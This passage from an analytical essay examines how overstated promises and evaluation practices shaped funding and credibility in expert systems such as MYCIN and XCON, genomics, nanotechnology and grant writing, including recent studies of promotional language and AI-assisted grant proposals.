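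Even so, this was an unusually careful assessment by people with a stake in the result. The developers designed the study and wrote it up, but they had few ways to bias the scores. They did not choose the patients or change the program for the test, and they could not influence the judges, who did not know what they were judging.

### Why good scores did not lead to use

The team had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and stopped work on its medical rules in 1978. A consultation usually meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, even though some of the answers were already available from another computer in the same building. Doctors preferred to phone a specialist. MYCIN also ran only on the kind of computer that research laboratories had. The developers could have rewritten it for smaller machines, but say that they "were not motivated to undertake this task". Six doctoral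 dissertations came out of MYCIN and related programs, but making the software run in a doctor's office would hardly have earned a student a doctorate.

The developers had believed that the world would adopt a program that performed well on an important problem, a view they later called naive. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the government medical agencies that funded them misread the first demonstration, on blood infections, as a sign that programs would be ready for use in hospitals as soon as someone added rules for other diseases. The agencies also seemed to think that a programmer could get those rules by copying sentences from textbooks. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, the team found money for its AI research but not for the medical side.

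McCarthy asked experts about selling MYCIN to doctors and got conflicting answers. Some had no objection as long as someone kept its rules up to date. MYCIN did not recognise the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, because scientists came to understand the disease only after the program was finished. Others thought MYCIN was nowhere near usable outside experiments, because it had no way of detecting cases it could not handle. The blind test could not settle the disagreement, because it did not cover any of the interaction between doctors and the program.

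Most expert systems never had even that much testing. The MYCIN team divided the development of a system into nine steps and wrote that only a few systems had reached the fourth, a structured test of performance, with MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, a program for finding mineral deposits, as the main examples. Essentially no one had formally tested whether the intended users would accept the system, which was the fifth step. Cohen and Howe (1988), in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, complained that their colleagues were still wasting chances to study the programs they built "at great expense".

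### What XCON saved

Digital Equipment let customers choose the parts of their computers, and many orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Staff checked each order by hand, which caused delays, and attempts to write a conventional program for the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote an expert system to check the orders, known as R1 at the university and XCON at the company.

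By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page. If accuracy here means the share of orders XCON got right, and the rate held throughout, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained mistakes. Digital had good reason to notice them, because workers cannot assemble a computer from the wrong parts. Assembly therefore tested XCON's accuracy every working day, a check that MYCIN never faced.

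The saving is harder to check. The same page says that XCON "was reckoned to be saving" Digital $25 million a year, but not who made the estimate. It was almost certainly Digital, since an outsider would not have had the company's records of orders and costs. Digital's employees also wrote much of the system's published history. In *R1 and Beyond*, Polit (1984) described moving to the company and advised other corporations on building up their own AI work. Members of Digital's expert-systems team wrote *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, about the lessons of a decade. These employees knew XCON better than anyone else, but their careers depended on its success, and their company sold computers to other firms interested in AI.

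The size of the saving also depends on what XCON is compared with. XCON may have saved $25 million compared with checking every order by hand, but a better conventional program or a simpler range of products might have saved part of that too. The teaching page also says that Digital had to pay for expensive rewriting to restore the system's operation, and the Digital team cites a 1987 paper on coping with the problems of "a very large rulebase". Without knowing how much this maintenance cost and whether Digital had already subtracted it, nobody can tell whether $25 million was the net gain. XCON was clearly useful to a company that kept using it for years, but the exact figure is much less certain.

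### What became of the successes

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, examined what had happened to early expert systems that companies had put into use. Only about a third of those first reported as successes were still in use roughly a decade later. Many well-publicised applications had turned out to be pure hype, and the market was about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had expected.

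Gill nevertheless concluded that most of the abandoned systems had not failed technically or economically. Users did not accept them, the developers left, nobody managed the move from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted. But managerial and technical failures are not easy to separate here. If a system stops being useful when its two programmers leave, one reason may be that nobody else can safely change its rules. People who had championed a system also had a motive to blame the organisation rather than the program.

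It is also hard to know whether a one-third survival rate is poor without the rate for conventional programs from the same years, since companies replace ordinary software too. But people had singled out these expert systems as successes, so the rate for all expert systems was probably lower.

Other evidence on use is mixed. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found very little use, often for routine jobs. The 12 senior managers interviewed for it thought British firms might lose their competitive edge by neglecting the technology, so they blamed the low use on slow buyers rather than weak products. The trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies, in its sixth volume, reported that corporate users had grown steadily more confident over three years because they had built a few systems and found that they worked, but that most of their computing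 departments remained sceptical. The newsletter depended on interest in expert systems, so it had a reason to find growing confidence but less reason to report the scepticism.

### Warnings during the boom

In 1984, while money was still plentiful, a panel at the conference of the field's American society discussed whether expectations for AI had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale, who was not involved in XCON, opened by describing a worst case for the next five years. DARPA's vehicles would not move, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rush to rename their projects because nobody would fund anything called AI. He thought this unlikely but wanted his colleagues to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

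Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried less about the public than about big companies, which were filling their new AI groups with people who had only read a book on the subject. He expected the companies' presidents to complain to the top of the Defense Department when these groups disappointed them. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could probably do it all in ten years. He admitted to the audience that he had not. He also had interests in both academia and industry, since he ran a university laboratory and had just started a software company.

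John McDermott, XCON's author, disagreed with them. He listed what buyers might misjudge, including how easily they could train staff to build a system, how many projects would succeed and how often a finished system would make mistakes. In each case he expected disappointed buyers to become better informed, not to withdraw their money. When an audience member asked which expert systems other than his own had succeeded in practice, he named five. He said he had no direct involvement with three and did not know how much money they saved or how regularly people used them, though he had heard that their users found them valuable. The other two were at Digital, where many salespeople were beginning to use one and a manufacturing plant was using part of the other.

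Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shake-out among the companies, but thought that a few key successes would sustain government funding. The panel does not fit MacKenzie's certainty trough neatly, because the builder of the best-known commercial system was among the more confident speakers. The warnings also involved some self-interest. Schank wanted young researchers to choose science over business, and a university laboratory like his would gain if they did.

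### Did overpromising cause the AI winter?

Many researchers blame hype for the "AI winters", the periods when funding dried up. *AI Perception vs. Reality* gives the same explanation, quoting the historian Thomas Haigh, who writes that the fallout from "an exploding bubble of hype" set off the real AI winter in the late 1980s. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Insiders had predicted a backlash, forecasters overestimated the market tenfold, and in 1995 Gill reported that many vendors had failed or reorganised and that large companies had cut back.

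But a collapse that follows inflated promises may have other causes. Some vendors sold specialised AI computers just as cheaper general-purpose machines were catching up, which would have hurt them however modest their claims. Programmes can also end for political reasons. An audience member at the 1984 panel recalled that DARPA had funded speech-understanding research from 1970 to 1975 and then cut it severely because people thought it had failed. Ohlander replied that the agency had sacrificed the programme to make room for newer projects, and that most of its other AI work had survived. He had not been there at the time, and he was speaking to researchers whom DARPA wanted for its next programme, so his account is not decisive either.

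Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on historical documents and 25 interviews with British AI specialists to question the idea of AI winters. Galanos argues that AI is a bundle of applications that continued to develop when trust and funding were low. The metaphor also suggests that winters return like seasons, but their causes included academic rivalry, political games and international competition.

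MYCIN illustrates the first point. Its developers did their main work in the 1970s, and the usual chronology puts an AI winter in the middle of that decade. But continued progress does not show that funding stayed steady, because researchers can lose half their grants and still improve their programs with the rest. Someone who uses "winter" to mean a shortage of money can therefore accept everything Galanos reports about the technology.

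The argument about political causes is a stronger challenge to the simple story that overpromising caused the cuts, but Galanos does not deny that promises mattered. In the thesis, Galanos writes that visionary researchers exaggerated what they could do in the short term, and that sponsors responded by steering AI towards narrower industrial and military uses. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much hype mattered. To measure that, a historian would have to compare programmes that made similar promises under different political conditions, or programmes in the same agency that promised different amounts. Until someone does, the evidence supports at most the claim that overpromising made AI easier to cut when sponsors wanted the money for something else.

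Changes of name make the size of the collapse hard to measure. During the boom, the market research firm INPUT quoted a software manager's prediction that people would soon apply the term AI to anything with "a slick algorithm". At the 1984 panel, a man from a large corporation said his group was already dropping the terms "AI" and "expert systems" in favour of "knowledge systems", to keep expectations down. Counting projects by their labels therefore overstates their number during the boom and understates it afterwards, even if the programmers are doing much the same work.

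## What do genomics and nanotechnology show about money and overstatement?

Programmers stopped using the name "expert systems" once it began to put sponsors off. By contrast, the names "genomics", the study of an organism's complete DNA, and "nanotechnology", the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, attracted money for years. People in both fields promised results by specific dates, and enough time has passed to check those promises. Genomics also produced many positive findings that researchers later retested with samples hundreds of times bigger.

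### What the Human Genome Project promised

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read all of human DNA, at a cost of about $3 billion. When scientists announced a first draft in June 2000, President Bill Clinton predicted that it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Francis Collins, who led the American side of the public project, expected genetic diagnosis within about ten years and the first treatments perhaps five years after that.

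By 2010 doctors could use genetic tests to diagnose many rare disorders caused by a single faulty gene, but most of the known variants linked to common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease changed a person's risk too little to guide treatment. American regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2008, no more than in a typical year half a century earlier, although the industry was by then spending about $50 billion a year on research.

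Nightingale and Martin (2004), in *The myth of the biotech revolution*, compared several measures of output with research spending and found that output had not kept pace. They concluded that medical biotechnology was spreading slowly and in small steps, as technologies usually do. According to BioEdge's news report on their work, *Is the biotech revolution a myth?*, they explained the high hopes by arguing that nobody will invest in a start-up or a Human Genome Project without believing that it could bring significant returns within a set time, so innovators and their sponsors have to create that belief. The people making the promises may well have been sincere, but equally sincere colleagues who expected slow progress would have found it harder to raise money and so would have had less influence on what the public heard.

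Counting drugs is a crude way to judge a science, because a cure for a fatal disease counts the same as a slightly better painkiller. A drug also usually takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to the market, so the drugs Nightingale and Martin could count in 2004 came mostly from research done before anyone had read the genome. Their figures were a fair test of the promises made for genetic engineering in the 1980s, but it was too early to test Collins's forecast. *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2007), a longer paper by Hopkins, Martin and colleagues under the same title, reached the same conclusion and called the idea of a revolution a misleading basis for policy.

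A British forecast about gene therapy, which treats disease by adding or changing genes, shows how much a forecast's accuracy can depend on its wording. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) describes a government white paper that offered £10 million for gene therapy research and suggested that regulators would license treatments within five to ten years. Months earlier, trials had stopped because two patients in a French study had developed leukaemia. In 2012 the European Commission licensed Glybera, a gene therapy for a very rare disorder of fat digestion. The forecast about licensing therefore came true within ten years, but almost nobody bought Glybera, and its maker let the licence lapse in 2017.

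Defenders of genomics can reply that its benefits came later than promised, and often in other areas. In 2023 Britain approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that turns down a gene called BCL11A. Geneticists had found the gene's role in the blood through genome-wide studies in 2007 and 2008. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, companies began designing vaccines within days, a benefit Clinton is unlikely to have had in mind. American drug approvals also recovered, reaching 59 in 2018.

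This is a good defence of the money spent on genomics, but not of the forecasts. Someone who developed Alzheimer's disease in 2000 gained nothing from a sickle-cell treatment 23 years later. A promise of success at any date and for any disease can hardly be proved wrong, and a funding agency cannot use it to choose between projects.

### How small studies found genes for depression

In the 1990s researchers could not afford to search the whole genome, so they ran candidate-gene studies, in which they picked a gene that seemed likely to matter and compared people who had different versions of it. For depression, an obvious candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein many antidepressants act on. In 2003 Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with a short version of a stretch of DNA near that gene. Other researchers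 had cited the paper more than 8,000 times by 2018.

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. But a psychiatrist could measure depression by diagnosis or severity, count childhood abuse or a recent divorce as the stress, and analyse men and women separately. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, describes this sort of flexibility and the modest samples that often accompanied it.

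Small samples also lead studies to exaggerate effects. In a 2018 study of about 480,000 people, each copy of the variant with the strongest link to depression raised the odds of depression by 4.4%. A study would need some 34,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. In 103 studies published between 2000 and 2009 on how candidate genes interact with the environment, the median sample was 345 people. With 345 people, half of them depressed, the variant would have to appear to raise the odds by about 35% for the result to be statistically significant. A study of that size that detected the variant's effect would therefore have overstated it about eightfold, even if the researchers had made no mistakes.

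Positive results were also easier to publish, and the published record was clearly biased towards them. In those 103 studies, 96% of the new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate earlier ones, and the failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones. It is harder to say how much of this bias came from career incentives, because nobody compared researchers who needed a positive result with researchers who did not. Many psychiatrists sincerely expected single genes to have large effects, so a sample of 345 seemed big enough.

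In 2019, Border and colleagues examined the 18 genes that researchers had most often studied for links to depression. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on the measure. They tested the best-known variants in 16 of the genes against eight measures of depression. Only one variant passed their deliberately lenient threshold, and only on one measure, where each copy changed the severity score by less than 2%. They found no sign that any variant made stress or trauma more harmful. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a 2023 study of a different set of candidate genes, also found very little and cites Border's result as a reason to give up the candidate-gene approach.

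Supporters of candidate genes objected that huge studies rely on crude questionnaires. Border's team simulated data in which a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports. Even then, their samples were large enough to detect effects big enough for the small studies to have found. In the real questionnaires, people who reported childhood trauma also had 66% higher odds of depression, as expected.

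The correction spread slowly. Two years later, *Biological, Psychological, and Social Determinants of Depression*, a review of recent literature, still described BDNF, one of the 18 genes, as associated with depression.

### How geneticists repaired the practice

In a genome-wide association study, researchers test variants across the whole genome without guessing which will matter. If they tested a million variants at the usual 5% level, they would expect 50,000 false positives. They therefore divide 5% by a million, which gives a threshold of 0.00000005. At that threshold, they would expect about one false positive in every 20 studies. They also try to repeat each finding in a separate sample of people.

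These rules changed researchers' incentives. A single laboratory rarely has enough patients to pass the threshold, so groups that used to compete to find genes for depression had to pool their data and share the credit. They also gained little by choosing a favourite gene, because every variant went into the same analysis. The change required cheap equipment for reading DNA at many points at once, which falling prices made available, but it did not require geneticists to become more honest.

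According to Kamran, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Major Depressive Disorder*, large studies of this kind have now linked hundreds of places in the genome to depression. Each has a tiny effect, which makes it hard to confirm. Border's team looked for the 16 strongest findings from an earlier genome-wide study in a separate British sample. They confirmed three, within the range of two to seven they had calculated for a sample of that size. The associations had become much more reliable, though a doctor still couldn't do much with any one of them.

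### From the laboratory to the newspaper

Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian professor of health law, has argued that scientists, universities, journals and the media each add to hype about genetics. Suppose a team finds a genetic variant that raises the risk of an illness by 4%. The scientists write at the end of their paper that the finding may point to new treatments, because their next grant application will need a practical use. The university's press office moves the treatments to the first paragraph, and the journal promotes the paper because it will attract attention. A newspaper then leaves out "may", and the finding ends up overstated without anyone having told an outright lie or being solely responsible.

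In a 2002 passage that Brown quotes, Caulfield warned that "genohype" could do the most harm to genomic researchers and the biotechnology industry, because the public would soon stop listening. This forecast was too pessimistic. Ten years later Britain announced a project to sequence 100,000 genomes, and governments have kept funding others. If hype rarely causes a field to lose funding, scientists have less reason to avoid it than Caulfield hoped.

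### A label with money attached

In January 2000 Clinton announced another large programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced its origins using interviews, congressional hearings and two decades of newsletters and press reports. A science lobbyist told them that the initiative was a way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences, at a time when the medical research budget was on course to double while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stood still.

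Officials defined nanotechnology as work with matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre, where unusual effects make new uses possible. In practice many people applied only the size range, which covers much of chemistry, materials science and electronics. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, call nanotechnology an umbrella term that gathered existing fields of research. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila, "It's nice to have something so broad that failure is not an option." Granqvist and Laurila report that public funding in the United States and the European Union rose tenfold between 2000 and 2005. Going by the initiative's own budgets, the rise in the United States was smaller, from about $270 million to $1.2 billion. Either increase gave people a good reason to call their work nanotechnology.

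The best-known forecast was loose in the same way. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation predicted that products dependent on nanotechnology would have a world market of $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years. If a $1,000 laptop contains a $50 chip with parts smaller than 100 nanometres, an analyst can count either $50 or $1,000 towards that total. By 2015 the chip industry was selling about $335 billion of chips a year, many with parts that small, and it would have kept shrinking those parts without the initiative. Someone who counts generously can say that the forecast came true, but that would not show what the initiative had achieved.

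### Who called themselves a nanotechnology company

Woolley checked 1,682 firms listed in five nanotechnology directories and found that only 298 could work at the nanoscale. For *Hedging Your Bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley interviewed 59 executives from 51 firms between 2004 and 2006 about how they used the nanotechnology label. They also used public documents to check what each firm could do, and found that only 31 of the firms met the size definition of nanotechnology.

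Of the executives at the other firms, 25% presented their company as a nanotechnology firm, and 46% did so only sometimes or were vague about it. The researchers combine the two groups and say that 71% overstated their connection to nanotechnology. A stricter count would include only the first group, about six people. Two-thirds of the firms came from personal referrals, so neither percentage is a good estimate for the whole industry.

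Executives spoke frankly about funding. One vice president said venture capitalists would look at any business plan with "nano" in it, because none wanted to have turned away the next Intel. The head of a company with "nano" in its name sometimes used only its initials, which hid the connection with nanotechnology. Investors probably looked beyond the name before investing. *Hybrid Vigor*, a study of start-ups working with carbon nanotubes, found that venture capitalists rewarded or punished firms according to how they combined science and technology in their patents, managers and partnerships.

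The label also led to understatement. More than half of the executives whose firms did have the technology hedged or avoided the label, some because they thought investors would take it to mean the company had no products. Granqvist and colleagues found no significant relationship between what a firm could do and how its executives used the label. But 46% of executives at capable firms claimed it outright, compared with 25% at the others, and with only 59 people in the study, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The label may have carried some information, though clearly not enough for an investor to rely on.

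### Drexler, Smalley and the machines nobody built

Much of the excitement about nanotechnology began with the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. They might bring abundance and much longer lives, or multiply out of control and reduce the living world to "grey goo". The few scientists who had heard of the idea by the early 1990s considered it science fiction.

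It was still useful. Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, gave talks at Drexler's conferences and later acknowledged that Drexler had inspired his interest in the field. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that researchers seeking government money had produced hype "way beyond Drexler".

Once nanotechnology had funding, its more frightening predictions became a liability. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity. Scientists had recently seen a public backlash against genetically modified food in Europe and did not want another. In 2001 Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible because the "fingers" they needed to hold atoms would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that assemblers would not need fingers because they would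 guide reactive molecules into place, much as enzymes do in a cell. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains their final exchange, in which Smalley accused Drexler of having scared children.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says that Smalley dismissed Joy's concerns out of fear for government funding. Smalley did have that motive. But Granqvist and Laurila cite written testimony from 1999 in which Smalley attacked Drexler's vision, some ten months before Joy's article appeared. Scientists were already lobbying for the initiative by then, so money may still have played a part, but Smalley could not have been reacting to Joy. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler,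 and that politicians believed they were paying for Drexler's version of the technology. But nobody had built an assembler. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the initiative, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such machines could achieve, and recommended experiments.

Funding did affect who got a hearing. Drexler's institute received no government money, which weakened its standing. Its allies testified to Congress in April 2003, but the initiative's workshop on social effects that December included none of them. The institute then began to play down self-replicating machines and talk more about benefits. Lack of funding did not make its supporters more cautious. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to combat poverty, overcome disease and clean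 up the environment. Molecular assembly had produced no such tools by late 2026.

### What exposed the overstatement, and who paid

Border's test came sixteen years after Caspi's paper, but its result was clear because both sides agreed on what a link between a gene and depression would look like. Collins's forecast could be checked once the date it gave had arrived. Woolley could expose individual nanotechnology firms by checking their products, but no result could have shown that the field as a whole had failed, because it included so much successful chemistry and electronics.

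The genetic claims mostly harmed people who had not made them. Psychiatrists carried out thousands of candidate-gene studies of depression and related traits, using public money and years of young researchers' careers. According to Brown, the Icelandic government encouraged people to invest in deCODE, a company that planned to search the population's DNA for the causes of disease, and many put in large sums. The shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value, and the company went bankrupt in 2009. Its research was still valuable, and the drug company Amgen bought it for $415 million three years later, too late to help the original shareholders. Brown also ran discussion groups with people with Parkinson's disease, who kept hearing about breakthroughs that then disappeared. One wanted scientists to wait until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use before announcing it to the public.

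In nanotechnology, the losses are harder to find. If a chemist relabeled a good project as nanotechnology to win a grant, the public still got good chemistry. But legislators could not tell what they had funded, and honest firms had to describe their work with a term that other companies had made less credible.

AI developers have the same kind of freedom that psychiatrists had, because they can choose among many benchmarks, instructions and scoring rules and advertise the best result. Larger tests and agreed thresholds would help, as they did in genetics. However, the serotonin transporter gene did not change between 2003 and 2019, whereas a company may replace an AI model within months, so a correction that took 16 years would be useless to its customers. AI tests are easier to repeat, because anyone with access to a model can do so in days without recruiting patients. But the test questions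 may have leaked into the model's training data, a problem that does not arise with a new sample of patients.

The genome forecasts are a good guide to promises that AI will cure diseases, because however quickly a program designs a drug, doctors still need years to find out whether it works in people. The forecasts don't help much with claims about translation or programming, where a customer can try the product on the day it comes out. The comparison with the "nano" label has a similar limit. A firm can rename its old statistical software "AI" as easily as a coatings company could put "nano" in its name, but a buyer can test the software on 100 past cases and count the errors, whereas few investors could check the size of particles in a coating.

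Smalley and his colleagues treated talk of catastrophe as a threat to their field, while the heads of several leading AI companies have warned of catastrophe. Because such warnings can also make a technology look powerful, AI executives may be protecting their funding whether they play the danger up or down, and they may also believe what they say.

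## Does competition for grants reward overstated claims?

Grant reviewers have to judge research before anyone has done it. An applicant who promises a robot that can look after elderly people within three years may therefore beat a more cautious rival proposing much the same robot. Funders usually keep rejected applications confidential, so it is hard to find out how often this happens. Researchers have studied the question by interviewing scientists and analysing the wording of proposals.

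### What AI researchers say about winning grants

When Galanos interviewed 25 British AI specialists, many wanted to talk about funding, although grants were not the study's original subject. A computer vision researcher said he had to be "kind of bullish" about what his work might achieve, because the research councils that award public money expected results. Another scientist said applicants are pushed to overemphasise likely outcomes because they have to excite the assessors. A computational neuroscientist complained that funding projects on the basis of promises "just produces better promises".

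Some interviewees also said funders did little checking after awarding the money. One said that his group promises one project and then does another, and that British funders set no checkpoints. A specialist in virtual characters recalled that funders used to ask for final reports but lacked the staff to assess them. Under such a system, applicants face few consequences for breaking a promise. A construction engineer said that his industrial sponsors, by contrast, gave him more money if they liked the work and went elsewhere if they did not.

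Funders also differ in how bold they want proposals to be. A professor of conversational AI said that reviewers for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, object to overselling and want a plausible method. In her experience, the European Research Council favours visionary proposals, and she had never won one of its grants because she found it hard to be visionary and realistic at the same time.

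One interviewee said that AI became a national priority in Britain after a senior colleague of his sat next to David Willetts, then the science minister, on a train to London. In his account, Willetts was working on a paper about seven great technologies that deserved public investment, and the colleague persuaded him to add robotics and AI. Willetts published *Eight Great Technologies* in 2013, with robotics and autonomous systems on the list, and the interviewee believed that much of the field's later public funding followed from it. But he had the story secondhand and could only guess why his colleague had made the case. Even if the story is true, it shows that one well-placed advocate can attract money, not that the colleague exaggerated what robots could do. Most of the other interviewees attributed the growth in funding to faster computers and more data.

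John McCarthy said in a televised debate in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. But he also thought it described his aim more honestly than "automata studies", the cautious title of an earlier collection of papers. He was interested in human-level intelligence, and was disappointed that the contributors to that collection had written about automata.

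A senior specialist in knowledge-based systems defended the AI pioneers' forecasts as "motivational statements" that politicians had mistaken for predictions. He said that qualifying them would have spoiled their effect. He may be right about what the pioneers intended, but a funder choosing between two proposals can't easily tell which promises the applicants mean literally.

Researchers may also have to deal with hype they did not create. Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 108 machine learning researchers for *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning*. They report that the researchers' communication problems included dealing with hype, explaining technical matters and the pressure to publish.

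Such interviews are good evidence that some researchers feel pressure to exaggerate. They are weaker evidence that exaggerating helps win grants, because applicants rarely know why reviewers chose one proposal over another, and those who lost have a motive to think the winners exaggerated.

### The rise of "novel" and "groundbreaking"

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, analysed the summaries of 901,717 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1985 and 2020. They looked for adjectives that had become more or less common, read examples of each, and counted an adjective as promotional if, in more than 30% of its uses, the writer could have dropped it or chosen a neutral word without losing information. Of the 139 adjectives that qualified, such as "groundbreaking", "robust" and "unmet", 130 had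 become more common. The share of summaries with at least one of them rose from 72% to 97%.

The combined frequency of these words roughly doubled, from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words, according to *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), describes the increase as more than 1,300%. That figure is the average of the separate increases for the 130 words, some of which hardly anyone used in 1985. "Sustainable" appeared once that year and rose by 25,157%, which raises the average a great deal.

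Even the doubling may be partly an artefact. Millar and colleagues judged each adjective by how people used it in 2020, so they could have missed words that were fashionable in 1985 and have since died out. Words also lose force through overuse. More than a third of the summaries from 2020 included "novel", which by then may have meant little more than "new".

Applicants may also be copying the funder's language. In a second paper, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) found that the same adjectives became 41% more common in the NIH's own funding announcements between 1992 and 2020. The NIH tells applicants that reviewers will score a project's significance and innovation, so a scientist who writes "innovative" may simply be addressing those criteria.

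### Do the words win money?

Peng and colleagues compared successful and rejected grant applications, using 13,520 from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 that staff at one American university had sent to the NIH or the National Science Foundation (NSF). At the Danish foundation, each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46% higher odds of success. From the least to the most promotional applications, the predicted chance of funding rose from 11% to 21%. The model controlled for the proposal's length, readability and cost, and for the applicant's age, gender, publications, citations and past success with grants. The results for the American applications were similar.

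These numbers make the effect sound larger than it usually is. Promotional words make up only about 1% of a typical application, so adding a percentage point means doubling them. Two applications more typically differ by 0.4 points, or about 11 words at the foundation's average length. If the Danish result holds for a change of that size, an applicant's chance of funding would rise from about 17% to 19%. Qiu and colleagues found that promotional words made up 1.02% of successful medical applications to the same foundation and 0.98% of unsuccessful ones, a difference of about one word in an application of average length.

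A small advantage would still matter to a scientist whose job depends on a grant, but the comparison can't show that promotional words caused it. Applicants with better ideas may write about them more enthusiastically. Peng and colleagues found some support for this, as applications with more promotional words also scored higher on novelty, measured by how unusually their references combined earlier research. Each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with a novelty score 1.4 points higher, where the median score was about 8. When these projects won funding, they also led to papers in more highly cited journals, either because the research was better or because the same people were good at persuading editors.

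However, novelty does not explain the higher success rate, because novel applications to the Danish foundation were no more likely to succeed than conventional ones. Novelty may make reviewers nervous and enthusiastic wording may reassure them, in which case some promotion helps good ideas get fair consideration. Or the wording may impress reviewers whatever the idea is worth. One of the researchers works for the foundation, which would presumably prefer the first explanation.

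To explore how promotional words might work, Peng and colleagues replaced them with neutral synonyms and had a computer program rate both versions of the text. The program usually rated the neutral version less positive, as would be expected, and some of the replacements were clumsy, such as "necessary need" for "imperative need". A better test would randomly assign real reviewers promotional or plain versions of the same proposals and compare their scores. Both teams call for further research into cause and effect.

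### Promotional wording and false claims

Counting adjectives does not measure overstatement directly. "Our novel method" is accurate if nobody has used the method before. "The program will find 95% of tumours within three years" contains none of the 139 adjectives but may be far too optimistic. To study overstatement in AI grants, researchers would have to compare the specific targets in old proposals with what the projects achieved. If reviewers had given their highest scores to promises that later failed, that would be much better evidence that competition rewards overstatement than a count of adjectives.

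Most of the evidence also comes from biomedicine. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found that the same promotional words became more common between 2000 and 2024 in papers from all 23 fields they examined, including computer science. Computer scientists therefore probably use such words in their grant applications too, but the finding is not evidence that their reviewers respond to those words as medical reviewers might.

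These studies also don't show that competition is responsible. Competition has certainly grown in some places. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that over seven years, Britain's main public funder halved the number of grants it makes while applications rose by more than 80%, so an average applicant's chance of success fell by more than 70%. But promotional language could spread by imitation even if money were plentiful. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, which offers a way to check. If competition drives promotional language, that language should have spread more slowly when grants became easier to win and faster when they became harder to win again.

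### Proposals written with AI

Applicants can now have a chatbot write the persuasive parts of a proposal. Twelve research funders received on average 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Using AI to write a proposal is different from proposing research on AI, but it is relevant to what reviewers reward.

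Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals, including rejected ones, that two American universities had sent to the NIH and the NSF. To estimate how much of each summary a language model had written or changed, they had a model rewrite summaries from 2021, before ChatGPT, noted which words it used more often than people did, and looked for the same pattern in later proposals. Signs of AI use rose sharply from 2023. One group of applicants apparently avoided it, while another used it for perhaps 10–15% of their sentences.

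At the NIH, proposals at the 75th percentile of AI use were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those at the 25th percentile. The researchers compared proposals by the same scientist, so the gap does not arise merely because more able scientists use AI more. They found no significant difference at the NSF.

The successful proposals do not seem to have won by making bolder claims. At both agencies, proposals with greater AI use were more similar to those the agency had funded the year before. Rewriting old summaries with AI hardly changed their measured similarity to earlier projects, which suggests that the ideas, and not just the prose, were more conventional. The estimates of AI use stayed much the same when the researchers left out promotional words. If AI did help NIH applicants, it may have done so by making their proposals look safe.

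Qian and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Scientists may use AI for routine proposals, which might have done well anyway, and write the risky ones themselves. The university's press office nevertheless presented the association as an effect in the title of its announcement, *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, as did Times Higher Education (2026) in its headline, *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*.

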